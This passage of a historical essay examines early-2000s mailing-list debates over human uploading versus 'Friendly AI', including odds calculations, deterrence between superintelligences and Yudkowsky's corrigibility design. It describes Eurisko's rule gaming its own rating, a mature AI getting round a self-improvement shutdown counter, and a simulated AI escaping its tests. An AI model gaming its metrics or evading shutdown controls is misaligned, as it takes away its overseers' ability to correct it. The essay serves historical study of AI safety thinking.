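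How much a small lead matters depends on how fast the improvement speeds up. Suppose one upload starts 1% more intelligent than another. If each improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, both grow exponentially and the leader stays 1% ahead. With intelligence doubling every hour, the follower is always less than a minute behind. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of intelligence, then by the time the follower is 100 times as intelligent as at the start, the leader is about 10,000 times as intelligent. Yudkowsky gave no equation, so he did not show that small differences would grow in this way. But a group of real people would probably start with differences much larger than 1%.

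He considered the Highlander scenario the default because a single failure at any stage would be enough to cause it. One member could get too far ahead, or someone could find a weapon that no defence could stop. He expected both dangers at every stage. Even if a group had a 90% chance of getting through each of 20 stages peacefully, and the stages were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of getting through them all.

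### Deterrence between Powers

On 13 March Yudkowsky argued that a thousand uploads on separate hardware would be safe only if the laws of physics gave defence an absolute advantage over attack. He thought this extraordinarily unlikely, given the history of weapons. He said the uploads would need a peace treaty, and he wanted the Sysop to enforce it. Den Otter proposed mutual assured destruction instead, the nuclear doctrine that nobody attacks because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. He admitted it was not very stable, but thought an evolving superintelligence was no better.

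On 15 March Yudkowsky replied that deterrence would fail between Powers for the same reasons it would fail with nanotechnology. Den Otter answered that if deterrence could work for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", it should work for highly rational Powers. He added that he would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind.

By 26 March Yudkowsky had conceded that independent Powers might live in a stable peace if defence beat attack, or if they could detect an unstoppable attack in time to launch an equally unstoppable retaliation. He gave this end state a 20–40% chance of being stable. But he wrote, "I really don't think you can get there from here." The group would have to progress from a basement laboratory to a set of independent Powers without anyone gaining the ability to strike first.

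Den Otter's appeal to rationality does not answer this objection. A rational Power would avoid a war it expected to lose, but it would have a reason to attack if it could safely destroy its rivals today and feared that one of them could destroy it tomorrow. The nuclear precedent supports him a little better, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs and built them slowly, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a lead that would grow within hours.

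Yudkowsky also considered a treaty based on superrationality, but dismissed it as "nonthinkable". Superrationality is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea that people who know they reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the others to make the same choice. Years later Yudkowsky developed a decision theory in which agents who reason alike cooperate for much the same reason, but that would not help uploads who had already become very different from one another.

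The writer Charlie Stross doubted that the uploads would have much to fight about. In November 1999 he wrote that there would be more than enough computing material for everyone until the uploads had expanded far beyond the needs of a human mind. Turning the Solar System into a computer would take a long time, so ordinary people might have many years before the competition affected them. "Where's this paranoia coming from?" he asked. Den Otter wrote in later messages that even if resources were never scarce, Powers might come into conflict for other reasons, so each would still have to worry about its security. Stross's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the uploads would fight over resources, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would fight out of fear.

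### The odds of July 1999

Yudkowsky had first tried to settle the matter with odds in March 1999. He argued that if Powers were hostile, only the first human to transcend would survive as a Power. He put a random person's chance of being that human at one in six billion, and said nobody's chance could be higher than one in a hundred. He added that everyone would have a reason to sabotage everyone else.

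On 25 July Yudkowsky turned this into a short calculation, which Paul Hughes quoted the next day. With six billion people in the world, a random person had one chance in a billion of being among the first six uploads. He gave den Otter an "extremely optimistic" 1% chance, and AIs an "extremely pessimistic" 10% chance of being benevolent. He concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI.

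Comparing the best case for one plan with the worst case for another is sound if the limits are real. Hughes accepted both figures for uploading but remained unconvinced, because Yudkowsky had not explained why AIs were likely to be benevolent. Yudkowsky's own estimate was 50%, but on 1 August he wrote that he thought 10% on some days and 70% on others. The supposed worst case was therefore an estimate he sometimes held rather than a real lower limit.

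The two figures also measure different things. The 1% is the chance of getting into the first group, and leaves out the risk that its members would then kill one another. The 10% is the chance that an AI would be kind, and leaves out the risk that a nanotechnology war would come before anyone could build it. Including both risks would probably lower the odds for uploading more than the odds for AI, at least if Yudkowsky's dates are right.

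Den Otter thought the 1% too low because the places would not go to random people. He argued that if half of all serious transhumanists joined, each would have a better chance, since "99.99...%" of the world's population lacked vision. If the figure were exactly 99.99%, 600,000 people would have vision. If they all competed for 6,000 places, each would have a 1% chance, and with fewer competitors the chance would rise. His objection to the 1% is reasonable, but he needed more than 10% to overturn Yudkowsky's conclusion.

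He estimated that uploading a group would give everyone on Earth a better than 10% chance of survival, and the participants up to 50%, depending on how fast AI and nanotechnology progressed. He reasoned that if the uploads kept the main parts of their personalities, the altruists would protect ordinary humans and the others would not risk a deadly conflict over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI.

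Yudkowsky thought the change of personality much more likely. He also replied that den Otter had compared only the results of the two plans and ignored how likely each was to happen. This matters because if uploading had only a 10% chance of arriving before AI or a nanotechnology war, its chance of saving humanity could be no higher than 10%, even if every upload was benevolent. Den Otter's estimates therefore assumed that people could change the order in which the technologies arrived.

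Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that had a 90% chance of killing him and a 10% chance of giving him total bliss. He said a rational person would look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter had offered him a 1% chance instead.

### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

On 14 March 2000 Yudkowsky put the chance that a Sysop would work at 30% or more. He put the chance that uploading would work for any given person without a Sysop at 0.1% at most, "even given the technology". He told list members to forget instincts and emotions and ask which number was larger.

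Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". The 0.1% followed from the Highlander scenario. If a thousand similar people upload and only one can win, each has one chance in a thousand. That reasoning is valid, but the result depends on the size of the group. Each member's chance would be 0.017% in a group of 6,000 and 17% in a group of six, which is about half the 30% Yudkowsky gave for AI.

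Den Otter pointed out that the group would probably be much smaller than a thousand. Yudkowsky replied that a smaller group would be less likely to obtain the nanotechnology it needed. That may be true, but Yudkowsky had defined the 0.1% as the chance for people who already had the technology.

On 18 March den Otter also objected that a number with no basis could be anything, including less than 0.1%. Yudkowsky then defended a range of 10% to 70%. He thought nobody could justify more than 70%, partly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations even though the universe is so old and large. In 1999 he had asked why, if Powers tended to expand, none of them had already consumed the Earth. Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first intelligent species, but Yudkowsky was 95% certain that they were not.

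He set the lower limit at 10%. He argued that anyone who gave less would have to be almost sure either that all Powers end up with hostile goals or that nobody can build a mind with stable goals, and that no one knew enough to be that sure.

Ignorance is a good reason to avoid extreme odds on a single question, but a plan that depends on several uncertain things can still have low odds. A project that must get four independent things right, with an even chance of each, has a 6% chance of success. Yudkowsky's range covers only whether stable goals are possible, not whether his team would choose the right goals, express them correctly and finish in time. He did multiply uncertainties when he discussed uploading. "It's not just one objection", he told den Otter, "it's *all* the objections."

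Den Otter found the 10–70% range somewhat optimistic but "reasonable enough". He then claimed the same odds for uploads, since they might agree on deterrence and would still have the 0.1% chance if deterrence failed.

Yudkowsky's concession about deterrence makes it possible to check this claim. If the end state has a 40% chance of being stable, the group needs a 25% chance of reaching it together to match the lowest figure for AI. If the chance of stability is only 20%, they need a 50% chance. To match Yudkowsky's 30%, they would need a 75% chance if stability is 40% likely, and if it is only 20% likely, even certainty of reaching the end state together would not be enough. Den Otter had not estimated the group's chance of reaching it together, and had said himself that synchronisation would eventually break down.

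### Counting particles

Den Otter called AI "just another blind gamble". In his reply of 18 March, Yudkowsky described both plans as gambles in which the prize was particles to compute with. Each person would get a share if AI worked, whereas the winner would get everything if uploading worked. The last column of the table shows the chances he gave multiplied by the prizes.

| Plan | Chance of success | Particles for the person who succeeds | Expected particles |
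|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% to 70% | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁶ to 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Uploading | 0.0000001% to 0.1% | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁴⁷ to 10⁵³ |

Even the lowest result for uploading in these ranges is about 1.4 times the highest for AI, and the highest for uploading is ten million times the lowest for AI. Yudkowsky also gave figures that included the rest of the galaxy, 10⁵⁸ particles against 10⁶⁷, but these increase both prizes by the same factor and so don't change the comparison. Someone who valued every particle equally should therefore have chosen to upload.

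Yudkowsky did not value them equally. On 13 March he had argued that a person with a thousand times as much mass could not have a thousand times as much fun. Den Otter replied that only a superintelligence could know that, but he also said that a Power could adjust its own emotions and create any simulated world it liked. This suggests that a Power could be happy with much less than a solar system.

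On 15 March Yudkowsky asked Den Otter whether he would rather have a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System or one chance in six billion of getting it all. Den Otter chose the guaranteed share, although he thought the example unrealistic. He said his real rivals were a small financial and technological elite, many of whom did not understand what their machines could do.

After Yudkowsky produced the particle figures, den Otter wrote that the issue was not just "greed" but "survival". Yudkowsky agreed, except that he would have deleted "just". Both men put survival well above resources, and this reverses the result. Even with the lowest odds for AI and the highest for uploading, AI is the better choice for anyone who values owning everything at less than 100 times an equal share. Few people would expect a billion times as many particles to make them even 100 times happier.

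Den Otter could not easily have gone back to counting particles, because his plan for peace makes no sense on that basis. If a thousand uploads divided 10⁵⁶ particles equally, each would get 10⁵³. If they fought until one remained, each would have a one in a thousand chance of getting all 10⁵⁶, which is also an average of 10⁵³. Deterrence is better only for people who prefer surviving with a share to probably dying in an attempt to get everything.

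The March messages contain no derivation of the lowest figure for uploading, one chance in a billion. In July 1999, Yudkowsky had given a random person the same chance of being among the first six uploads. If the lowest figure had been ten times smaller, uploading would not have won at every point in the table.

### One person and everybody else

Den Otter also resisted the numbers because he did not count every kind of survival as success. In January 2000 he had assumed a 50% chance of extinction by AI for the sake of discussion, though privately he thought it much higher. But an AI that spared him might still torture him or leave him in "some backwater simulation", so even on the 50% figure he put the chance of paradise at no more than 25%. In March he wrote that having 0.1% control over a situation was better than having none.

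Yudkowsky thought that control was only a means to survival, and that it made no sense to die for it. He told sayke that nobody controls their own neurons, and that keeping control just means using whatever tool is most likely to work. Den Otter could consistently have preferred a small chance of freedom to a larger chance of protection. But if he accepted a 0.1% chance of freedom and a 10% chance of protection, he would have had to value life as a free Power more than 100 times as much as life under a Sysop, which he had called "certainly better than nothing".

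All these odds are for one member of the group. Yudkowsky said that the right choice was the same for selfish people and altruists, but his comparison of 30% with 0.1% applies only to selfish people. In the Highlander scenario, each of a thousand uploads has a 0.1% chance of winning, so somebody is certain to win. Who wins makes little difference to the other six billion people, as long as the winner is kind to them.

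For humanity, the choice depended on whether a victorious upload was more likely to be benevolent than an AI, and on which could arrive before a disaster. Yudkowsky regarded humans as a special case of AIs and was no more hopeful about their motives than about those of other AIs, so he preferred AI because he expected it to arrive sooner. Den Otter's claim that altruistic uploads would protect everyone else could have been a reason to prefer uploads, but he had also said that even the most benevolent person might easily become a genocidal Power.

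The two men also disagreed about what a delay was worth. Den Otter thought that if the Singularity would probably kill him, an extra decade of life mattered. Yudkowsky calculated what a decade would be worth to the whole species. He assumed that an average of 100 million people had been alive over the past 50,000 years, which comes to five trillion years of human experience. Another ten years for six billion people would add only about 1%. He told den Otter that he was "only doing the calculations for den Otter".

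The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the decade look small by comparing it with the lives of people who were already dead. For a 30-year-old who would otherwise die at once, ten more years would make life a third longer, and this was as true of everyone else that age as it was of den Otter.

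## Friendly AI as the Singularity Institute's answer to the upload advocates

By March 2000 Yudkowsky was defending an estimate that a designed AI had a 10% to 70% chance of turning out well. An upload advocate could fairly reply that nobody should build a machine with those odds. Over the next fifteen months he came to treat benevolence as an engineering problem rather than a gamble that people had to accept. The Singularity Institute published his solution, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001.

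### From a coin flip to a design problem

In 1999 Yudkowsky had thought nobody could make an AI keep a chosen motive, which left speed as the main thing people could control.

Den Otter complained in March 2000 that the public would hardly be calmed to hear that AIs might kill everyone but would at least find the meaning of life. Yudkowsky replied that this was not quite what he had said. He thought that people could not avoid facing the risk from AI, and that the sooner they faced it, the less likely something else was to wipe them out first.

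Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop in the same month. He argued that den Otter, whatever his goals, would do best to support a Sysop whose instructions let him achieve them. Yudkowsky admitted "a significant probability" that other goals would override those instructions. But den Otter did not believe in objective goals, so he had less reason than most people to expect an AI to discover some and abandon its instructions.

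At this stage Yudkowsky trusted the Sysop partly because he thought of it as a tool. When another subscriber asked to take the Sysop's place and enforce the peace himself, Yudkowsky refused, saying, "You're an agent, not a tool." By June 2001 he had dropped this distinction, writing in *Creating Friendly AI* that a Friendly AI "isn't a tool" but a mind, independent of its programmers and at least as capable as a human. He wanted an AI that understood its purpose well enough to notice when its instructions were wrong, unlike a toaster oven, which will set fire to bread as blindly as it toasts it. Since he no longer saw the AI as a tool, he needed a new reason to trust it more than a person.

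Yudkowsky's ideas about morality had also changed. He took an objective morality to be a set of moral claims that anyone could prove without first accepting some other moral claim. He had once rejected any plan for a world without such a morality, simply because one might exist. He now thought people should prepare for both possibilities. If moral truths existed, a good AI would find and follow them. If they did not, the AI would still need goals, and its makers would have to give it a sound way of arriving at them. He called his theory of how an AI might do this "very tentative" in April 2001, two months before the institute published it.

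### How the AI would learn its goals

Yudkowsky was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, so he put less effort into listing good behaviour than into designing an AI that would want to learn what good behaviour was. He hoped that such an AI would not resist correction if its goals were wrong.

His solution was for the AI to treat "Friendliness" as the name of something outside itself that it did not yet fully understand, and to treat whatever the programmers told it as evidence about that thing rather than as a definition of its goal. In his example, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. An AI that treated the keystrokes as evidence would work out that the programmer had meant one thing and mistyped it, whereas an AI that took them as a definition would now have two goals, one of them meaningless.

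The AI could then apply the same reasoning to the programmer's mind. A prejudice or a bad argument can distort what a person believes, just as a slip of the finger distorts what the person types. The AI would trace each goal back to what caused its makers to choose it, and discard any that came from a mistake. It would welcome corrections because they brought it closer to what it was trying to achieve.

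A young AI would object as strongly as it could when it thought the programmers were wrong, but would usually then defer to them. Yudkowsky reasoned that an immature AI would have little common sense and was more likely than the programmers to be mistaken. Once it matured, it could undo any harm their corrections had done, unless the harm was permanent.

The design depends on the AI starting with good enough standards. A year later Yudkowsky told Leitl that the mind could catch its makers' errors "if the mind can see the mistake as a mistake". An AI with a sufficiently distorted idea of what counts as a mistake would examine its goals, approve of them and keep them. Yudkowsky hoped that the necessary standards were simpler and more robust than a full description of human values, but he had no working system to demonstrate this.

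He did have an example of the problem in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule achieved almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Another stated that all machine-invented rules were terrible and should be deleted, and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat solved the problem by preventing the program from altering a small part of its code.

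Yudkowsky thought that Lenat's method would work for a young AI but fail once the AI could rewrite all of its own code. By then the AI would have to understand why certain changes were harmful and decide against them. He compared such an AI to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but cared about the people he would have hurt.

### Programmers as samples of humanity

Yudkowsky also had to explain why the AI would not impose his own opinions on the world. He pictured each person as having three layers. The bottom layer contains the mental mechanisms that at least 99% of people share. The middle layer contains qualities that vary by degree, such as the strength of an emotion, and the top layer contains an individual's beliefs and experiences. The AI would learn from its programmers at first, but it would try to base its final goals on the lower layers and leave out the programmers' personalities.

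Yudkowsky expected selfish wishes to largely cancel out when the AI combined everyone's wishes, because each favours a different person. Wishes for the general good would reinforce one another. In his example, a boy wants all of a candy bar and a girl wants to share it equally. A compromise would give the boy three-quarters, but Yudkowsky thought half each was plainly fair, and that the AI should follow the large majority who would agree.

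This works for selfishness, but it protects less against a preference that most people share and that harms a few. If most people despised the same small minority, adding up their wishes would strengthen the prejudice. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI would also correct the factual errors behind the prejudice, but then the outcome would depend on how much of the prejudice rested on those errors.

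An upload, by contrast, has to begin with one person's top layer, including that person's grudges and loyalties. But it also has the lower layers intact, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would have to reconstruct them by studying people.

### Whether an AI or an upload should go first

*Creating Friendly AI* includes an FAQ entry on whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that, ideally, the AI would be so obviously trustworthy that people would choose it "even if you had a working uploading device right in front of you". This claim is stronger than his argument about timing, because it would still hold if uploading arrived first.

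He thought that an AI could prove its character through "wisdom tournaments", in which it would work out how it would have acted if half its mind were switched off, its information were false, its code had faults and it had an urge to kill. If it still behaved well, it would have passed tests "that would have broken Gandhi". It could also set aside its memory of a solution and solve the same problem again, which no human can do at will.

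These tests resemble den Otter's plan to try out upgrades on slow copies of himself, and they carry a similar danger, because a simulated AI with an urge to kill might escape. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "not quite sure how to get around this problem". His best idea was to let the real AI read every thought of the imagined one, but not the reverse. He also wanted two layers of safeguards, and would abandon the tests if the weaker layer failed.

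He gave an evolutionary reason for distrusting uploads. In his example, four equally able people want to lead a tribe. The first openly wants the privileges, and the second honestly says he would do no better than anyone else. The third sincerely but wrongly believes that he would be the best leader for everyone. The fourth claims to believe this too, but is lying. The tribe has no reason to support the first and is good at spotting liars, so the third does best. Evolution would therefore favour people who seek power while sincerely believing that they want it for others' benefit.

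This improves on Yudkowsky's earlier warnings about human nature because it explains why the wrong volunteer for uploading might pass Michael Lorrey's lie detectors. Yudkowsky thought that a mind without this history was no more likely to develop beliefs biased in its own favor than in favor of a tadpole in a puddle. That may be true of a mind that engineers write from scratch, but it is less clear for today's language models, which learn from human writing that includes a great deal of self-serving argument.

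He saw no advantage in uploading a group either. Human groups are often more trustworthy than individuals because outsiders can see through a person's excuses. He compared humans to Lego bricks, which people must combine to get the shape they want, and AI to clay, which they can mould in one piece. A single AI that did not make excuses for itself would not need companions to catch it doing so. But the programmers might have moulded it less well than they thought, and a group of different minds would offer some protection against that.

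*Creating Friendly AI* also contains a point in favour of uploads. Yudkowsky warned against giving an AI a survival instinct, noting that other instincts limit human selfishness, while a machine that valued only itself would be selfish "like a bacterium". He doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists knew enough to reproduce the human limits, which an upload would have from the start.

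### When a less trustworthy AI would be acceptable

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should be less likely to fail than an upload, which might have a bad character or damage itself while upgrading. If people could not be sure of this, they might still launch the AI, provided the extra risk was small compared with the danger of a catastrophe while they waited.

To illustrate this condition with invented figures, suppose an AI would turn out well 70% of the time and an upload 80% of the time. If waiting for the upload carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, the upload plan succeeds 48% of the time, so the AI is the better choice. If the risk is 10%, the upload plan succeeds 72% of the time and is slightly better. The two plans are equally likely to succeed when the risk is 12.5%.

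Yudkowsky now had an argument that did not depend on dates, but he still needed the nanotechnology deadline to justify launching an AI that fell short of his ideal. He also argued that AI should come before nanotechnology because a successful AI could help people manage nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to protect them from a bad AI.

### The Sysop and the uploads that would follow it

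Yudkowsky kept uploading in his plan but moved it to the end. In the scenario he favoured, a Friendly AI would become superintelligent, develop nanotechnology and either build a Sysop or turn itself into one. Everyone alive would then receive an offer to upload, along with one six-billionth of the Solar System. Those who declined could stay on Earth, and the Sysop would refuse to upload anyone against their will.

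The method he described as classic would even have met den Otter's demand for continuity. A microscopic robot would study a neuron until it could predict the neuron's behaviour, then take over its work. Repeating this for every neuron could move a mind into a computer without interrupting consciousness.

He also answered Hanson's prediction that uploads would copy themselves until they lived at subsistence level. He argued that anyone who created a new mind would have to give it a minimum share of matter, energy and computing power. A lineage could then create no more minds than its members' resources could provide for, however cheap copying became.

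People would otherwise be free to do as they liked with their own share. Yudkowsky imagined that someone who hated interference might never notice the Sysop unless he tried to turn his property into a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house, in which case he would get an "illegal operation" error.

Yudkowsky had two main reasons for wanting one authority over the whole Solar System. He feared that if many superintelligences arose independently, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor. If each had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred was. He also worried that if perfect defences did exist, a cruel ruler could shelter behind them and torture trillions of simulated people, and nobody outside could stop it.

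A Sysop would reduce the number of cards to one, which on the same assumption would cut the danger from 63% to 1%. But if that one card was bad, nobody would be left to resist it. The case for a Sysop therefore depends on how far the first AI can be trusted. Yudkowsky left the decision about a Sysop to the AI, which was supposed to reject the idea if his reasons were wrong.

### Leitl's claim that a seed AI becomes a Blight by default

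In June 2002 Leitl attacked the whole project on Extropians, in a thread called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?". He said that he liked AI "just fine" but did not want a superhuman one improving itself while people were "trapped outside". He complained that Yudkowsky kept referring critics to an unreadable document of more than 800 kilobytes. Since he did not know the details of the design, he criticised features he thought any such controlling AI must have.

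On 9 June Leitl wrote that any seed AI that took off would by default become a Blight and destroy life on Earth as a side effect of its growth. He accused Yudkowsky of claiming to constrain the unknowable, arguing that the AI would pass through "uncharted expanses of complexity" and that Yudkowsky, not being a Power himself, could not know its path.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed to constrain the AI's growth. He wanted to create a mind with good intentions, which would help solve problems its makers had not foreseen. He also denied that disaster was the default at "current levels of computing power", arguing that anyone clever enough to build a seed AI would probably be clever enough to avoid ruining it.

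In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but no easier to understand how to make one friendly. When computers are slow, only a genius can build an AI, and a genius might also work out how to make it friendly. With enough hardware, an ordinary programmer might build one, or somebody might create one by accident. Methods such as artificial evolution would also become competitive, and he thought they made friendliness harder to achieve. If safety then slowed a project down, humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

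By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, Leitl's prediction would become more plausible every year. Yudkowsky's assurance was about his own time, and it no longer applies because developers now have vastly more computing power than anyone had in 2002 and rely heavily on it in place of a detailed theory of intelligence.

He had at least planned for the AI improving itself faster than expected. The AI would count the improvements it had made since the programmers last checked on it. After 50,000 it would stop trying to grow and call them, and after 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. Separate code would force a shutdown at 51,050 if the AI had not shut itself down. An AI that made one improvement every second would call its programmers after about 14 hours and shut down some 17 minutes later if nobody checked on it.

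This would help protect against a young AI that grew too quickly. But Yudkowsky accepted that a more mature AI would notice the mechanism and could get round it, so the AI would have to agree that stopping was wise. The counter could not protect against an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, which was Leitl's worry.

Leitl's argument also has a weakness, because it applies to uploads too. An upload that grew into a Power would pass through states no human could foresee. Leitl could only say that it would start from a human mind and that he wanted its early growth to be slower.

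### Who could be trusted to build one

Leitl also argued that humans were too limited to make a decision on this scale. He did not trust anyone's judgement, including Yudkowsky's. In an earlier message he had predicted that a very small group would write down what it believed was the consensus and enforce it through "a despot proxy".

Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. He wrote that when humanity's entire future was at stake, any personal influence by the AI's makers was "undue influence", and that Friendly AI was meant to prevent it. He did not think a vote would solve the problem, since even two-thirds of the people on Earth could make a moral error or have no right to impose their views on the rest.

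Leitl thought it took "some nerve" to talk of avoiding undue influence while planning to create a seed AI, which would affect the future enormously and irreversibly. Yudkowsky explained that the programmers would serve only as sample humans. He wrote that if Leitl turned out to be the saner of the two, the AI should have no special reason to listen to its maker instead. When Leitl insisted that he would trust nobody "who goes on two legs", Yudkowsky told him to turn the problem over to a Friendly AI.

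That reply is circular, because a person would first have to build the AI and decide that it was ready. Yudkowsky's design might keep his tastes out of the AI's goals, but a few people would still be taking an irreversible risk on behalf of everyone else. Leitl was right to treat the launch as a separate decision.

But someone would also have to choose the first people to upload and decide when they could begin to enhance themselves, so Leitl's distrust of humans gives no clear reason to prefer uploading first. It is a better argument for pursuing neither uploads nor Friendly AI, a course Yudkowsky thought would end in extinction.

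### Whether absolute enforcement is evil

Leitl's third objection was less to the rules the Sysop would enforce than to its complete control of the hardware on which everyone would live. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", whatever the nature of the deity. He preferred rules that people work out among themselves, because no participant is all-powerful and the rules can adapt.

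He saw two ways an AI might get its ethics, and disliked both. If it asked people to judge each case, it would keep interrupting them, and others could still sway the result. If it learned today's morality once and enforced it forever, society would stagnate. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would instead learn the process people use to form and revise their moral views, so that its own views could continue to improve.

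Yudkowsky also asked whether the laws of physics were evil, since nobody can break those either. He saw no moral difference between preventing a shooting by making the gun fail and preventing it by threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the first method worked better and caused less fear. He could not see why making slavery physically impossible was worse than outlawing it imperfectly.

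Both men objected to controlling thought. Leitl had raised the possibility that an AI might adjust people's plans before they acted, "eliminating even thoughtcrime". Yudkowsky called that "entirely evil" and defended only blocking harmful acts.

His comparison with slavery is persuasive as long as the rule is a good one. But American law once required people to return escaped slaves, and a perfect enforcer of that law would have stopped everyone who hid them. People sometimes discover that a rule is wrong because others disobey it. If disobedience were impossible, the AI would have to discover its errors by thought and observation alone. Leitl's objection is strongest here, though it shows that absolute enforcement is dangerous, not that it is evil under every possible set of rules.

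Leitl had once been willing to upload people such as the Amish by force, but in June 2002 he asked Yudkowsky to drop the phrase "forcibly upload" from an account of his views. He now said that those who refused uploading would probably become "Godfood", but that this involved "no iron fist" because they would have made an informed choice. Under a Sysop, they could have refused uploading and survived.

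By this time Yudkowsky regretted having brought up the Sysop. He complained that it made people think of a tribal chief and kept them from understanding Friendly AI, which was a separate idea. A Friendly AI might be weaker than the people around it, or one of many equals. It only had to be trustworthy enough to take sole control if that proved necessary. Leitl thought any single controlling power would greatly reduce choice, while Yudkowsky expected to have more choices under a good one than society and physics then allowed him.

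Leitl did agree with Yudkowsky that research on Friendly AI had value, "especially if you can produce a waterproof argument". Yudkowsky had pointed out that events might lead to a seed AI whatever Leitl wanted, in which case Leitl had better hope that the theory of Friendly AI was as advanced as possible.

### Goertzel and Clemmensen on SL4

Yudkowsky also heard from people on SL4 who disagreed with him but did not prefer uploads. One was Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of Webmind, a company that was trying to build an AI. In October 2000, after the two had exchanged comments on the list, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, while still working within a human economy. Even so, Goertzel later called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on AI that he had read in many years.

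Yudkowsky hoped either to change his mind or to persuade him to prepare for a faster rise anyway. *Creating Friendly AI* explains this advice with a toll bridge. A cautious investor assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many as expected, mostly in heavy trucks. The paper argues that an AI designer should be cautious like the engineer and assume that the AI might go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours.

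The speed of this rise also affects the case for uploading. If Goertzel was right, the first AI would not immediately decide everyone's future, so its makers might have time to correct it, and other people might use it to improve brain scanning and enhance themselves. If Yudkowsky was right, the first AI would decide everyone's future before it could help anyone upload, unless it chose to wait.

In January 2002 Damien Broderick reposted Dan Clemmensen's survey *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) to SL4 after Clemmensen mentioned that he had lost it. The survey covered nanotechnology, genetic engineering, brain implants and AI as possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but not uploading. Clemmensen doubted that implants would help much, because nobody had shown that the brain had unused potential that a better connection could tap.

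Clemmensen favoured a partnership between ordinary people and computers. The computer would store information, calculate and show the results as three-dimensional animations, while a person with a joystick and a microphone would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions. This needed better software but no breakthrough in neuroscience or the theory of mind. Once such a team became slightly more creative than the cleverest human, it could rewrite its own software. He expected it to make the best possible use of every computer on the internet within a few hours.

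Clemmensen thought it futile to design a benevolent superintelligence, because another group might finish first, or the result might be good or bad regardless of what its designers did. He also thought that delay could not prevent a bad outcome and would deny the benefits of a good one to everyone who died in the meantime. Yudkowsky had held a similar view before he took up Friendly AI.

But Clemmensen also warned that a team's human members might be racist, fascist or otherwise fanatical, and that their ideas would shape the team until it "outgrows" them. He expected the transition to last up to several weeks. If the people involved could do serious harm in that time, their choice of goals mattered. The same warning applies to the first uploads, and is why Yudkowsky wanted to keep the makers' personalities out of the AI.

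### What Yudkowsky later thought he had got wrong

Yudkowsky changed his mind again a few months after the argument with Leitl. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising in late 2002 what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done. He compared his plan to loading a gun, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger. By 2001 he had recognised that an AI might be unfriendly, but he still wanted to start programming. He had known that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, yet he had not really believed that the Singularity itself could go wrong.

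He also rejected the way he had argued. He had argued carefully that going ahead at full speed was the wisest choice available, but he now saw that a plan could be better than every alternative and still kill everyone. The safe rule would have been not to proceed until he knew there were no hidden dangers.

This undermines much of the case he had made to den Otter, which rested on AI having better odds than uploading. A plan can have better odds than the alternative and still not be good enough to attempt. If both are likely to fail, people have a strong reason to look for another plan or to gain time. This does not make den Otter right about uploading, which would also need good enough odds to be worth attempting.

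Yudkowsky showed more interest in enhancing humans at about this time. A reader of the 2008 essay quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement. He offered to contribute his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and deal with the American drug regulator. He thought humanity was giving the matter too little attention to support such work, while computers kept getting faster. Three years of that funding would have been at least a thousand times the $300,000 he had once wanted for three years of work on AI. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote the message before or after his change of heart.

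Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that such caution would make the institute irrelevant. He pointed out that the institute was one small group among many and had chosen a harder version of the problem. He thought somebody else would probably build the first powerful AI, and he wanted to make that one as safe as possible. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Yudkowsky answered that neither a shortage of time nor less careful rivals made the problem easier.

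Legg was right that others would build powerful AI first. But Yudkowsky had also learned that he had greatly underestimated the work of making AI friendly. In 2001 he had expected friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI. In 2008 he told Legg that "Do the right thing" was not a module to add to an AI, because "it is the AI".

In 2004 Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. He proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on those wishes where they agreed. This resembles his earlier idea of adding up everyone's motives, except that the AI would consider improved versions of people.

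Upload advocates wanted real people to become more intelligent and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict what people would decide if they were more intelligent, so that nobody had to become a Power first and nobody could seize control in the process. The prediction would have to be very accurate, and if the AI could make it only by simulating people in detail, it would be creating something close to uploads to find out what people wanted.

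## Proposals to hold back AI until uploads were ready

Den Otter and Leitl both expected AI to be easier to make than an upload, so both of their plans depended on slowing AI down. Den Otter wrote little about how to do this. Leitl wanted regulation, and in June 2002 Yudkowsky pressed him for details. Two decades later, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to AI, partly to give people time to become more intelligent.

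### Stopping individual researchers

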